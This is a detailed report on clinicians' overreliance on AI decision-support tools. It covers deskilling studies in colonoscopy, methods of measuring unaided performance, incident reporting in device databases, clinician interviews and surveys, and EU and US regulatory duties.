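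The Norwegian measure ignores polyps under 5 mm, so it could also have missed a fall in detection that affected only small growths. The Polish endoscopists found as many advanced adenomas per colonoscopy after AI was introduced as before. If they mainly overlooked tiny adenomas, the same decline in Norway would hardly have changed the results.

Pedersen and colleagues offer another explanation, that the effect exists while endoscopists alternate between working with and without AI but fades once the AI is removed. Such an effect might not show in their averages, because the experienced endoscopists performed about 174 colonoscopies each after the removal. If detection fell by six points in the first 20 and then recovered, the average would fall by only 0.7 points.

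Length of exposure doesn't explain why the results differ. The experienced Norwegians performed about 181 colonoscopies each with AI, several times the Polish average. But the tool didn't improve their detection rate even while it was on (26.7%), and some endoscopists found its sound signal disturbing. Removing a tool has little effect on people who paid little attention to it. The similar baseline rates of 28.4% and 28.3% don't show that the two groups were equally skilled, because they count different findings.

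A third study found no decline, even though endoscopists alternated between working with and without AI, as they did in Poland. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura et al., 2025) analysed 4,712 colonoscopies over three years at a Japanese centre where AI was installed in half the endoscopy rooms. Endoscopists who had found adenomas in at least 25% of patients before AI was introduced went on improving in the rooms without it, and the others showed no significant change. However, ordinary learning over three years could have hidden some loss of skill. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on the study, also notes that the study team included developers of the tool.

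The Polish result is therefore a good reason to measure unaided performance, but it doesn't establish that AI erodes skill. There is even less evidence from outside colonoscopy. *Augmentation or erosion?* drew on searches of four databases, across all specialties, in July and August 2026, and the Polish study is its only evidence of lost unaided skill. It covers a selective set of studies that leaves out the Norwegian trial, so there may be other relevant studies. Despite this limited evidence, 77% of physicians in a US survey reported in Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* worried about losing skills through over-reliance on AI.

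### Skills that trainees never acquire

The Association of American Medical Colleges describes deskilling as the dulling or loss of a skill that a doctor has learned. A trainee who has always worked with AI may never learn the skill. A before-and-after comparison can't reveal this, because the trainee has no earlier unaided performance to compare against. The right comparison is with similar trainees who learned without the tool.

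The less experienced Norwegians had each performed between 100 and 1,000 colonoscopies before the trial, so they were not complete beginners. AI clearly helped them while it was on, raising detection from 31.9% to 39.5%. Detection was 36.3% after the AI was removed, but the increase over the starting rate probably wasn't a lasting gain. Three of the seven, all of whom had started with fairly low rates, performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase, so the better detectors counted for more in the final average. Once the analysis accounted for who performed each colonoscopy, the odds ratio for detection after removal compared with before AI was 1.03 (0.79 to 1.34).

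These endoscopists' first-phase and last-phase colonoscopies were about 17 months apart on average, so one might expect them to have improved even without AI. Their patients in the last phase were also older, and fewer had inflammatory bowel disease. Both differences should have made polyps more common, and the odds ratio doesn't adjust for them. Perhaps the AI slowed the endoscopists' learning, or they had already reached a plateau. Telling which would require a comparison group of trainees who never used the tool.

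*Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists* pooled five randomised trials with 3,158 patients and found that AI raised adenoma detection while these endoscopists used it. The review's priority question for future research is how they perform without AI after training. To answer it, researchers could randomly assign trainees to learn with or without AI and then test them all without it.

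The remedies differ too. An experienced doctor who has become careless may need only occasional practice, but a trainee who never learned the skill needs more than a refresher. In a letter about the Polish study, Levartovsky and Kopylov recommend regular sessions without AI for trainees and structured tests of competence. A hospital could also require trainees to reach a set standard unaided before they start using the tool.

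### Unaided sessions as a routine measurement

Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in another letter, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, argue that clinicians can safely practise a task less once a tool does it reliably, as long as the institution preserves the skills they need if the tool fails or misleads them. They recommend scheduled practice without AI and separate audits of performance with and without it.

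The hospital should fix the unaided days in advance, as the Polish centres did, so that nobody can save the easy patients for those days. It also needs a record of unaided performance from before it introduced the tool, because comparing AI days with unaided days in the same month measures how much the tool helps but can't detect a loss of skill that affects both.

A hospital group can avoid the main weakness of the Polish study by introducing the tool at different sites at different times. If unaided detection falls from 28% to 22% at the first site, and from 28% to 25% over the same months at a site that doesn't have the tool yet, something other than AI probably accounts for about three points of the first site's six-point drop.

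These measurements require many patients. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 28.4% to 22.4%, a department would need about 820 unaided colonoscopies before introducing AI and about 820 after. If it performs 400 colonoscopies a month and does one in ten without AI, collecting the second group will take about 20 months. Results for individual endoscopists would take far longer.

Patients may lose some benefit when AI is unavailable. Budzyń and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised adenoma detection by 8.1 percentage points. At that rate, about 66 of the 820 patients would have adenomas that the endoscopist would find only with AI. Most of the extra growths that AI finds are small, and *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a review, notes that no randomised trial has yet shown that AI reduces cancer cases or deaths. AI also leads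 endoscopists to remove more harmless polyps, so some patients would avoid an unnecessary procedure without it.

The loss could be smaller than the trials suggest. Budzyń and colleagues point out that endoscopists in those trials may have performed worse than usual in the comparison group because they were using AI on other patients. However, in a conference report covered by HMP Global Learning Network, 0.11% of patients developed bowel cancer between 6 and 36 months after a colonoscopy in the AI era, compared with 0.21% before it. If AI caused the whole difference, that would be one fewer such cancer per 1,000 colonoscopies, but colonoscopy may also have improved in other ways between the two periods.

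For scans and X-rays, the hospital can avoid this drawback by testing staff on old cases. If it ran a small test before introducing the tool, the unaided half of that test provides a baseline. Ten clinicians who each read 60 new archive cases a year without the tool would provide 600 readings, enough to measure a change in accuracy to within about five percentage points if the cases are equally difficult. As with the earlier test, a good result is only partly reassuring. Withholding advice case by case is more realistic where the task allows it.

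### Outages and withdrawal

During an outage, clinicians work unaided without anyone having to withhold the tool, but outages are rarely long enough to measure performance. If a department performs 20 colonoscopies on a day when the AI is down, the margin of error on its detection rate is about 20 percentage points. The results may also be skewed because other systems failed at the same time or managers postponed the harder cases. An outage is more useful for finding out whether staff noticed that the tool was off, how long they took to notice and whether they knew what to do instead. The hospital should log the start and end times, then review the cases in between for findings that the tool would normally have flagged. The review also lets the hospital recall patients whose findings were missed.

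If a hospital withdraws the tool permanently, it can measure clinicians' performance for longer, as in the last phase in Norway. It should pool results from all its clinicians and report the first few weeks separately, because a short-lived drop would disappear in an average over several months. If it withdraws the tool from one site at a time, the remaining sites can show whether detection is changing for other reasons. If the tool is still safe to run, the hospital can also keep it running in the background during those weeks and have a second clinician check whatever it flags. This would protect patients while staff readjust and show which findings staff had stopped looking for themselves.

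## Incident reports and clinicians' own accounts

A hospital has to organise every method described so far, but incident reports arrive without a planned study. Staff file them when something goes wrong or nearly does, so they can reveal rare and serious events that a sample of cases would miss. However, several things have to happen before a case of overreliance is reported in a way that lets readers recognise it.

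### Why reports seldom arrive

Suppose a doctor sends a patient home because the software marked no fracture on an X-ray that shows one. Someone first has to notice the fracture, perhaps a radiologist the next day. The doctor then has to connect the mistake with the software, which is hard when the software marked nothing. Finally, the doctor has to report the event and describe it as a problem with how they used the software. Many would write only "missed fracture", and the hospital would group the report with its other missed diagnoses.

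Some invented figures illustrate how few errors might lead to a recognisable report. If staff notice half of the errors, trace 30% of those to the software, report 20% of those and describe half of those reports as problems of use, the hospital receives 1.5 recognisable reports for every 100 errors (0.5 × 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.015). At that rate, the emergency department in the quarterly review, with about 24 omission errors a quarter, would receive one such report about every eight months.

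Medical devices in general have similar reporting problems. *AI as a Medical Device Adverse Event Reporting in Regulatory Databases* attributes under-reporting to staff who don't realise that a device was involved, don't know how to report it, or work where people often don't report events. Someone reporting overreliance may also have to admit that they didn't check the tool's output. HIT Consultant quotes Dheerendra Kommala, chief medical officer of the patient-safety organisation ECRI, who warns that hospitals can overlook early signs of risk when clinicians don't feel safe reporting concerns.

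### Reports to the US regulator

Researchers have mostly studied reports in MAUDE, the medical-device database of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Manufacturers and hospitals must report certain events to it, and anyone else may do so voluntarily. The first systematic analysis of machine-learning devices in MAUDE, which Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite, appeared in 2023. It covered 266 reports filed between January 2015 and October 2021:

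| Main problem | Reports | Reports that described harm |
|---|---|---|
| Device | 248 (93%) | 33 (13%) |
| Use | 18 (7%) | 10 (56%) |

Harm was about four times as common in reports of use problems as in reports of malfunctions (relative risk 4.2, 95% confidence interval 2.5 to 7). This doesn't mean that mistakes in use are four times as dangerous, because the two kinds of problem are reported differently. Manufacturers filed 241 of the reports, and they must report a malfunction that could cause serious harm even if it hurt nobody. A mistake in use may come to light only because it hurt a patient.

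None of the 18 use problems was clearly a case of a clinician accepting wrong advice. Eleven were mistakes in operating a device, such as choosing the wrong settings or positioning a patient badly. Six involved consumers whose home heart monitor was unsuitable for their condition. In the last case, the user of an insulin-dosing program gave the recommended insulin but not the recommended carbohydrate, and the patient's blood sugar fell too low.

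Some overreliance may be hidden among the device problems, because the researchers assigned each report to a single category by its main cause. If an algorithm mismeasured a scan and a doctor acted on the result without looking at the images, the event would count as a device problem. The main cause in 25 reports was a wrong or inaccurate result from an algorithm, but the category doesn't show whether a clinician could have caught it. In 11 other reports, users caught a problem in time, such as an excessive dose of insulin or radiation. Cases where a clinician accepts a wrong dose may be reported less often, because the clinician may never find out about the error.

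A later analysis found more reports but little more about how people used the devices. Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, linked 943 reports from 2010–2023 to a set of 823 devices. The database listed 857 as malfunctions, 84 as injuries and two as deaths, though the people who reported the deaths did not blame the device. A laboratory system that identifies microbes and a home blood-glucose meter together accounted for 594 of the reports. A doctor on the ward can rarely check a laboratory's identification of a microbe, so following a wrong one would seldom count as overreliance.

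None of the reports gave the location of the event, and 73% didn't state whether the reporter was a health professional, compared with 43% of reports on medical devices in general. Babic and colleagues note that MAUDE doesn't track how human factors and the software interact. Some reports listed as malfunctions described user mistakes, such as using expired test strips.

A device can make a wrong prediction without malfunctioning. Babic and colleagues give the example of a device that predicts an 80% chance of disease in a patient who turns out not to have it. The device may be working properly, since one in five patients with that score should be healthy. If a doctor ignored a normal test result and treated the patient because of the score, that could be overreliance, but there would be no device fault to report.

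Manufacturers seldom report user error as a potential risk either. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found that they did so for only 30 devices, or 4.3% of those studied.

*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) combined MAUDE reports with safety notices from 18 European countries. Of the 903 devices studied, 826 appeared in neither source. Thirty-one had at least one recorded "usage" problem, and manufacturers had recalled 12 of these (39%), compared with 31 of the other 872 (3.6%). After adjustment for other characteristics, devices with a usage problem had 3.3 times the hazard of recall, but the 95% credible interval (similar to a confidence interval) ran from 0.97 to 10.7.

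The analysis doesn't show that usage problems caused the recalls. Usage problems also include use the manufacturer didn't expect, which is closer to misuse than to overreliance.

None of these analyses can show how common overreliance is, because MAUDE doesn't record how often clinicians use each device. Sebin and Karaman Sebin likewise conclude that such reports show AI can be involved in real harm, but can't be used to reliably estimate how often this happens.

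### Patient-safety databases

Hospitals also send incident reports to patient-safety databases, which cover more than device faults. Pennsylvania's statewide database received 326,672 reports in 2025. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Patient Safety Events* (Taylor, 2025) describes a preliminary exploration of AI-related events in that database. Searching for "AI" or a tool's name will find reports in which staff blamed the software, but it can miss overreliance because the report may mention only a missed fracture.

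The patient-safety organisation ECRI ranks AI in diagnosis first and the failure to recognise and report harm fifth among its top ten patient-safety concerns for 2026, according to Healthcare Innovation's *AI for Diagnostics Tops ECRI’s Patient Safety Challenge List*. ECRI advises health systems to encourage staff to speak up about problems with AI and to investigate what they report. The list doesn't show how often clinicians overrely on these tools, because it ranks concerns rather than counting events.

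Some health systems have started to flag AI-related events and collect reports of them centrally (Healthcare Innovation, *Merging AI Risk Management Into Patient Safety Reporting*, 2026). Flagging makes the reports easier to find, but someone still has to establish whether the clinician followed the tool and could have recognized that it was wrong.

### Events that come close

None of these analyses describes an event in which an investigation established that a clinician had overrelied on a tool. The closest clinical example is a report that Babic and colleagues discuss. In January 2019, a patient had a HeartFlow analysis, which uses a CT scan to estimate blood flow through the heart's arteries. The result was negative, but the patient later developed serious chest pain, and another scan showed that the first result had been wrong. Doctors urgently referred the patient for cardiac catheterisation.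 HeartFlow's investigation attributed the false result to an analyst's mistake, not the software.

The negative result may have led a doctor to make an omission error. To establish overreliance, an investigator would need two pieces of information that are missing from the published account: whether the doctor would have acted differently without the result, and whether symptoms or other tests contradicted it at the time.

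Reliance is much clearer in one of the consumer reports from the 2023 analysis. A home heart monitor displayed "normal sinus rhythm", meaning a regular heartbeat, while its user was having a heart attack. The user said they delayed seeking emergency care because of the result. Another consumer received a reassuring result from the monitor but called an ambulance anyway.

However, the monitor wasn't designed to detect heart attacks, and the heart's rhythm can be normal during one. The output may therefore have been correct, and the user's mistake was to treat it as ruling out a heart attack. This was misuse, as defined earlier. The report is still informative because the user explained how the output affected their decision, an explanation the HeartFlow account lacks.

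The unnecessary antibiotic prescription at Penda Health is a better-documented example involving a clinician, but it came to light through case review rather than an incident report.

Press coverage of device reports has the same limitation as the reports themselves. *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* describes TruDi, a navigation system for sinus surgery that had been on sale for about three years when its manufacturer added AI in 2021. The FDA had by then received unconfirmed reports of seven malfunctions and one injury, and it has received more since. Even a large rise in reports wouldn't show that surgeons had trusted a wrong display over their own judgement, and wider use of the device could explain part of the rise.

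### What interviews reveal

Clinicians can describe influences that they wouldn't put in an incident report. For *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, Dreher, Sauer and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 trainee general practitioners in Germany between March and June 2026. Fifteen used AI at least several times a week, most often to generate possible diagnoses. Three acknowledged that its outputs had strongly influenced them or come close to doing so. The paper doesn't report whether the AI's advice was wrong in those three cases, so they can't count as confirmed overreliance or even as near misses.

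The interviews suggest why a trainee might defer to a language model. One used AI partly to make up for missing supervision, explaining that in hospital you call the senior physician, but without one at hand you're more inclined to ask AI. Time also affected how much trainees checked. One said they sometimes debated an answer with the AI when they had time.

Most of this use took place on personal devices with free applications. Seven of the trainees' practices had no AI built into their systems, so their logs would not show this use. Dreher and colleagues don't say whether the practices had approved these applications. A practice that has approved no AI tools may still have a problem with overreliance.

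Some trainees also described reassurance that the reliance ratios can't detect, because the doctor and the AI agree from the start. Nine used AI to check an assessment they had already made, and one described a false sense of security when the AI suggested the same idea. Another warned that a leading question tends to produce an answer that confirms the doctor's suspicion.

Interviews are a poor guide to how often AI misleads people, because they capture only the errors that people noticed. Twelve trainees had encountered false or contradictory information, but one pointed out that noticing a mistake takes some knowledge. Dreher and colleagues also warn that participants may have given socially desirable answers. Fourteen said that clinical decisions remained theirs, and they do sign the prescriptions, but this doesn't show how much the AI influenced what they prescribed.

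Clinicians may also find it easier to imagine overreliance in other people. *Investigating the Potential Effects of Medical AI Systems on Physician Autonomy* (Grosser, Sauerbach and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews from 2024 with seven German hospital physicians who had used an AI tool for antibiotic advice. Some expected AI to cause automation bias or a loss of skill, and one imagined that "people might stop reasoning for themselves". One physician said disagreeing with AI would make them feel uncertain, while another said it would not make them question themselves. The study was a small test of an interview guide, so it can't show which reaction is more common.

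### Stated trust and actual reliance

Del Gaizo, Del Gaizo and Shahoumian (2026), in *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, surveyed 65 radiologists who read scans remotely. In routine work, they had access to software that marks suspected bleeding in or around the brain. The table gives the number who agreed with each statement:

| Statement | Agreed |
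|---|---|
| I trust the AI when it agrees with my interpretation | 33 (51%) |
| I trust the AI when it conflicts with my first impression | 2 (3%) |
| I check a scan less thoroughly if the AI calls it negative | 4 (6%) |
| Frequent false alarms make me second-guess my decisions | 20 (31%) |
| The AI makes me less likely to overlook a subtle bleed on a busy shift | 23 (35%) |
| I feel legally vulnerable if I override the AI | 21 (32%) |

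Although the second answer suggests that almost none of these radiologists would follow a wrong alert, 20 said that frequent false alarms made them doubt their decisions. A radiologist could therefore distrust an alert and still change a report because of it, particularly if overriding the software feels legally risky. Similarly, the AI can prevent a radiologist from overlooking a bleed only if they look again at a scan that first seemed normal.

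The 6% who admitted to checking less thoroughly may be an underestimate. People who realised they were missing bleeds because of the software would probably start checking again, so those most affected may not know it. In the mammography experiment with eye tracking, experienced readers missed many more cancers when the software left them unmarked. But the radiologists using the bleed-detection software thought poorly of it, and only 12 found its false alarms acceptably rare. They may have kept checking as thoroughly as before, in which case a more accurate tool could produce more complacency. Del Gaizo and colleagues treat the 6% as the radiologists' perception, not a measurement of their behaviour.

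In the written comments, seven radiologists also mentioned that the AI's output sometimes arrived late or wasn't available while they were interpreting the scan. A simple log can miss this problem, as one did at Penda Health.

### What an incident form should ask

To make overreliance visible, an incident form has to record what the tool displayed, what the clinician did and what the clinician could have known. The following set of fields is a proposal that hospitals would need to test. The entries describe the invented fracture case from the start of this section:

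| Field | Example entry | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Tool, version and settings, or "not supplied by the hospital" | Fracture software, version 3.2, standard threshold | Software |
| What the tool displayed, including nothing, and when | No mark, 14:02 | Software |
| Clinician's view before seeing the output | Possible wrist fracture | Clinician |
| Final decision | Sent home, 14:05 | Patient record |
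| Right answer and how staff established it | Wrist fracture, radiologist's report next day | Investigator |
| Evidence available at the time and whether the clinician looked at it | Fracture visible on second X-ray view, which the doctor didn't open | Investigator |
| Whether the output, or its absence, affected the decision | "Yes, I took it as an all-clear" | Clinician |
| Working conditions | Eleven patients waiting, no senior doctor on site | Clinician |
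| Was the tool wrong? | Yes | Investigator |
| Was there a problem in how the clinician used it? | Yes | Investigator |

The last two questions need separate answers because a tool can be wrong and a clinician can also fail to check it. Reviewers can use the field on available evidence to distinguish overreliance from bad luck.

The clinician fills in only three fields, since a longer form would probably come back with many blanks, like the reports in MAUDE. When the clinician has used a tool on their own phone, the software can't supply the details automatically. Staff are unlikely to admit to using such a tool if they expect punishment, so the hospital should make clear that it wants the information to prevent further errors.

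A doctor's answer about whether the output affected their decision is useful but has the same weakness as stated trust. A doctor who has just learned about a missed fracture may blame the software, or may not realise that it influenced them. The investigator should compare the answer with the software's timestamps and, if possible, ask another doctor to read the X-ray without the output. Babic and colleagues suggest that manufacturers report significant changes in training data or conditions of use every three months, which could help the investigator find out whether a recent change contributed to the error.

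The hospital should use these fields for every missed or wrong diagnosis that involved a tool, even if the reporter doesn't mention the tool. Staff would then no longer have to trace the error to the software or describe it as a problem of use. In the earlier calculation, removing those two steps would raise the number of recognisable reports from 1.5 to 10 per 100 events, if staff still reported 20% of the errors they noticed. The hospital would still miss 90 of the 100 events, but it could use the ten reports to decide which cases to look for in its logs.

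## Who must watch for overreliance under current rules

Checking for overreliance takes staff time, so how often anyone does it depends partly on who is required to. None of the rules, guidance and standards described here requires anyone to measure how often clinicians follow wrong advice. The EU's AI Act comes closest, because it names automation bias and places duties on both developers and hospitals, but for most clinical decision support those duties don't start until August 2028. US rules mostly address developers, and the main US guidance for hospitals is voluntary.

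*Augmentation or erosion?* points out that when a clinician reasons alone, an identified, licensed person is accountable, but AI advice spreads accountability across developers, deploying organisations and users. The duty to watch for overreliance is divided among the same parties. A developer can monitor the software without seeing how clinicians use its outputs, while a hospital that monitors its clinicians may not know which outputs were wrong.

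### What the AI Act requires of developers and hospitals

The AI Act sets its heaviest duties for "high-risk" systems. Most clinical decision support that counts as a medical device falls into this group, because an independent body must assess it before sale. The Act also lists some uses as high-risk, such as triaging emergency patients.

Article 14 requires the developer, before release, to design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The developer can build oversight measures into the software or specify measures for the hospital to carry out.

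Awareness of overreliance is a modest goal, since planted errors misled the physicians in the first Lahore trial despite their training. Article 14 doesn't require developers to show that clinicians catch wrong outputs, so they might argue that a clear on-screen warning is enough. Testing whether clinicians catch deliberately wrong advice would provide much better evidence that the design works.

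Article 26 binds the deploying organisation once it uses the system. Dennstädt, Hastings and colleagues (2026) explain in *The EU AI Act* that a hospital must follow the developer's instructions and assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". It must also monitor the system's operation, report serious incidents and retain the logs it controls. A hospital that breaks these rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

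The monitoring duty refers to the operation of the system and to the instructions for use. A fracture tool that marks 90% of fractures, as promised, is operating normally even if doctors have stopped looking at the X-rays. A hospital could therefore monitor the tool's accuracy, find nothing wrong and reasonably believe it had complied. But if the developer's instructions told hospitals to compare assisted and unaided readings every year, the duty to follow them would make that comparison compulsory.

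Hospitals must keep the logs for at least six months, which is often too short for studying reliance. A department that uses a tool on 400 patients a month would need about 20 months of logs to reach the sample size calculated earlier for a tool that is wrong in 1% of cases. The Act also requires the system to log events that help identify risks, but it doesn't specifically require a record of what the clinician thought before seeing the output.

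Under Article 72 of the AI Act, the developer must keep collecting and analysing data on the system's performance for as long as it is in use. Hospitals may supply some of these data. The Act originally required the European Commission to issue a binding template for the developer's monitoring plan. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* replaced this requirement with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027. The template could still include a question about how developers will find out whether clinicians catch the system's errors, but developers would not have to answer it.

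### When the duties start, and which tools escape them

The amending regulation also postponed Articles 14 and 26 to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, including medical devices. Guidance written before the change can mislead hospitals. For example, in June 2026 Dennstädt and colleagues told hospitals to prepare for August 2026, which was the correct date at the time. They also cite a survey in which only 26% of hospital representatives felt ready for the Act.

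The amendment postponed the two articles of the Act that matter most for overreliance, although a commentary in the National Law Review rightly argues that it is not a broad pause in AI regulation.

Older tools may be exempt for longer. The Act will cover a high-risk system that was on the market before the relevant date only if its design later changes significantly. According to the European Union, what counts is when the developer sold the first unit of that type and model. If a developer first sells a fracture tool in 2026 and never changes its design, a private hospital could buy it in 2029 and neither Article 14 nor Article 26 would apply. Developers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities, which may include some public hospitals, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design never changes.

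This exemption spares developers from redesigning products already in use. But if complacency grows with familiarity, users of the exempt tools most need watching. The exemption also gives developers a reason to avoid significant changes, including ones that would reduce overreliance, such as hiding the output until the clinician has recorded an opinion.

The Commission could also weaken these duties before they start. It has until 2 August 2027 to decide where existing product law already gives equal or better protection, and it can then limit the overlapping parts of the AI Act, including Article 14 but not Article 26. EU device law requires manufacturers to reduce the risk of use errors but doesn't mention automation bias, so treating it as equivalent to Article 14 would lose the Act's only explicit reference to the problem.

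The other change, proposed in the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), would go further. It would simplify the device rules and move them to a different part of the AI Act's list of product laws. Hardly any of the Act applies directly to products in that part. Product law is supposed to take over the Act's technical requirements.

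If lawmakers treated medical devices as they have treated machinery, hospitals would no longer have a duty under the AI Act to assign competent overseers or monitor use, though developers would still have to design for oversight. When the European Union moved machinery to that part of the list in July 2026, it instructed the Commission to write the design requirements, including those in Article 14, into machinery law, together with the rules on developers' monitoring and incident reporting. The instruction didn't include Article 26, which contains the hospitals' duties. The July regulation left medical devices where they were, so for now they remain under Article 26 with the 2028 date.

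The AI literacy duty in Article 4 already applies to hospitals. It took effect in February 2025 and is not limited to high-risk systems. Developers and deployers originally had to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy among their staff. Since July 2026, they have only had to take measures to support its development, without guaranteeing that any individual reaches a particular level. A hospital could probably comply by running a course on automation bias, without checking whether anyone became better at catching errors.

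### Surveillance under EU device law

Until 2028, the Medical Device Regulation is the main binding EU law on decision support in use. It requires manufacturers to plan and run post-market surveillance, systematically collecting data on a device's quality, performance and safety throughout its life. Manufacturers must also report serious incidents and statistically significant increases in less serious ones.

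The regulation covers some of what clinicians do. Manufacturers must look for systematic misuse in follow-up studies of devices on the market, and the definition of an incident includes a use error caused by a device's ergonomic features. If a screen makes "no result yet" look the same as "no fracture found", and a doctor sends a patient home because of it, the event fits that definition. The law is less clear when the screen is well designed but its users have gradually stopped checking the device's results. A manufacturer could argue that its device worked as intended and the doctor made a clinical error.

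Surveillance also depends on information reaching the manufacturer. The regulation requires EU countries to encourage clinicians to report serious incidents, but any duty to report comes from national law. As the earlier calculation on incident reports illustrated, very few cases of overreliance are likely to arrive in a recognisable form, so a manufacturer that waits for complaints may see none. To find overreliance, it would have to ask hospitals for samples of accepted outputs or pay for repeat reader studies, and the regulation does not specifically require either.

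### Foreseeable misuse as a design problem

Manufacturers can use two international standards to address human error before release. ISO 14971 covers risk management for medical devices, and IEC 62366-1 covers usability. Both are voluntary, but manufacturers commonly use them to show that they meet the law.

ISO 14971 requires a manufacturer to consider "reasonably foreseeable misuse", meaning use that the manufacturer did not intend but that results from readily predictable human behaviour. This definition of misuse is broader than the one used earlier, and it can include overreliance. If the instructions tell radiologists to examine every image and some predictably accept the software's result without doing so, the manufacturer has to estimate and reduce that risk and can't dismiss it as the radiologists' fault.

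The standard also ranks the ways of reducing risk. A manufacturer should first try to make the design safer, then add protective measures, and only then rely on warnings and training. For a tool that misses some tumours, a safer design might withhold the result until the radiologist has marked the image. A protective measure might send a random sample of accepted results to a second reader. A label stating that "the clinician remains responsible" is a warning, so it comes last, although it is often the cheapest option.

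IEC 62366-1 describes how to find use errors. The manufacturer specifies who will use the device and where, identifies situations in which a mistake could cause harm, tests early designs, and observes representative users with the finished product. A use error can be a failure to act, so the standard can cover omission errors. The manufacturer doesn't have to design against "abnormal use", which means deliberate violations that no interface could reasonably prevent. Skipping a check because the tool has nearly always been right shouldn't count as abnormal use, since a different interface can make skipping harder.

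The final test can reveal an obvious design fault but can't measure how common overreliance will be. The FDA's general human factors guidance suggests at least 15 participants per user group. If the test includes one wrong output and all 15 participants catch it, nearly one in five clinicians might still miss it in practice. The participants are also new to the tool, so the test can't show how clinicians behave after months of correct outputs. ISO 14971 partly addresses this by requiring manufacturers to collect information after release and revise their risk estimates, but that information has the same gaps as device surveillance.

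### How the FDA treats automation bias

In the United States, most duties depend on whether the FDA regards software as a medical device. A 2016 law exempts decision support for health professionals if it does not analyse medical images or signals, works from medical information, supports a professional's decisions, and lets the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations. Software that marks medical images therefore always counts as a device.

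FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), issued on 29 January to replace a version from earlier that month, explains how the agency interprets these criteria. Its definition of automation bias covers commission and omission errors. The guidance is not binding. It describes for developers how the agency will classify their software, and it creates no duty to monitor how clinicians use that software.

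The FDA considers automation bias when it applies the fourth criterion. It argues that the bias increases in urgent situations because users don't have time to consider other information, so it treats software for urgent decisions as a device. For example, a developer can usually avoid device regulation if its software estimates a patient's future risk of heart trouble from blood pressure, smoking history and similar facts. Device rules apply if the software predicts heart trouble within the next 24 hours.

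For less urgent software, the FDA recommends that developers describe the intended patients, the data behind the algorithm, its validation results and any missing information about the patient. Developers "may need" to run usability tests. In this guidance, the FDA thus treats the opportunity to review a recommendation as protection against overreliance.

An explanation helps only if clinicians read it and it exposes the error, and experiments give reason to doubt that explanations are enough to prevent overreliance. In the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, explanations did not significantly protect clinicians from biased predictions. Physicians using CORA often abandoned a correct answer when a source seemed to support a wrong one.

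People can also over-rely on decision support when a decision isn't urgent. The FDA lists drug-interaction warnings among the functions it doesn't regulate as devices, but in a prescribing experiment by Lyell and colleagues, drug alerts misled students whether or not the students were interrupted.

Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), a law firm's commentary on the early January version of the FDA's guidance, objects that physicians make urgent decisions all the time and that the agency cites only one paper on automation bias, from a 2004 aerospace conference. The criticism of the citation is fair, and the later version cites the same paper, but better clinical evidence for automation bias now exists. There is much weaker support for the claim that urgency increases it.

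According to Cooley, the 2026 guidance also relaxed the FDA's expectation that software offer more than one recommendation to avoid device regulation. The agency now generally won't enforce device rules against software that offers only one, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. A single recommendation gives the clinician nothing to compare it with, but a longer list isn't necessarily safer. In the study of rare blood diseases, some physicians did worse when the right disease was missing from a list of ten.

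The changes followed pressure for lighter rules. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports that critics of the 2022 guidance, including the chairman of the Senate health committee, thought it went beyond the law and held back innovation. In RAPS's *FDA relaxes oversight of general wellness devices*, FDA commissioner Marty Makary argues that a "rubber stamp" no longer suits software that improves over time. But if software keeps changing after release, that is also a reason to monitor how people use it.

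### What US developers and hospitals must do after release

When software counts as a device, US law requires both hospitals and manufacturers to report some events. If a device may have contributed to a death, the hospital must report it to the FDA and the manufacturer. If it may have contributed to a serious injury, the hospital must report it to the manufacturer. The rule explicitly includes events caused by user error, so it can cover a death after a clinician followed a wrong output. Doctors' offices are exempt, and nobody has this duty for decision support that isn't a device, so a fatal mistake involving a drug-interaction alert could go unreported even if everyone followed the rule.

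The FDA published draft guidance for AI-enabled devices in January 2025. *FDA's human factors expectations AI-enabled software functions* (Henry and Forton, 2026) describes its advice on use-related risks, interface design and testing with users. *Impact of the New FDA Guidance (December 2025)*, a commentary by the consultancy Design Science, lists overreliance among the use risks the FDA highlights. This advice fits the problem better than the guidance on decision support because it concerns how people use the output. Like other FDA guidance, it isn't binding, and most of its advice on users applies before release.

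In September 2025, the FDA also asked for public comments on how to detect changes in the performance of AI-enabled devices once they are in use. Its questions covered both the tools' accuracy and how clinicians interact with them. The request creates no duties, but it shows that the agency regarded how to detect these changes as an open question.

Lee, Choi and colleagues argue in *Co-Lifecycle Governance for Learning Medical AI* that the US approach relies on manufacturers to monitor themselves and handles planned updates better than unplanned drift. They describe the EU approach as relying instead on documentation that lets others reconstruct what a system did. Neither approach directly addresses clinicians gradually becoming more deferential to a tool, because that change is unplanned and doesn't show up in the developer's technical file.

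Electronic health records come under separate federal rules. Since January 2025, developers who want federal certification for their records software have had to let users see details of the predictive tools they supply, such as intended use, known limits and external validation results. For simpler, rule-based decision support, the software must also let hospitals export feedback showing what action the user took. This feedback could help a hospital study reliance, but the rule doesn't require anyone to analyse it.

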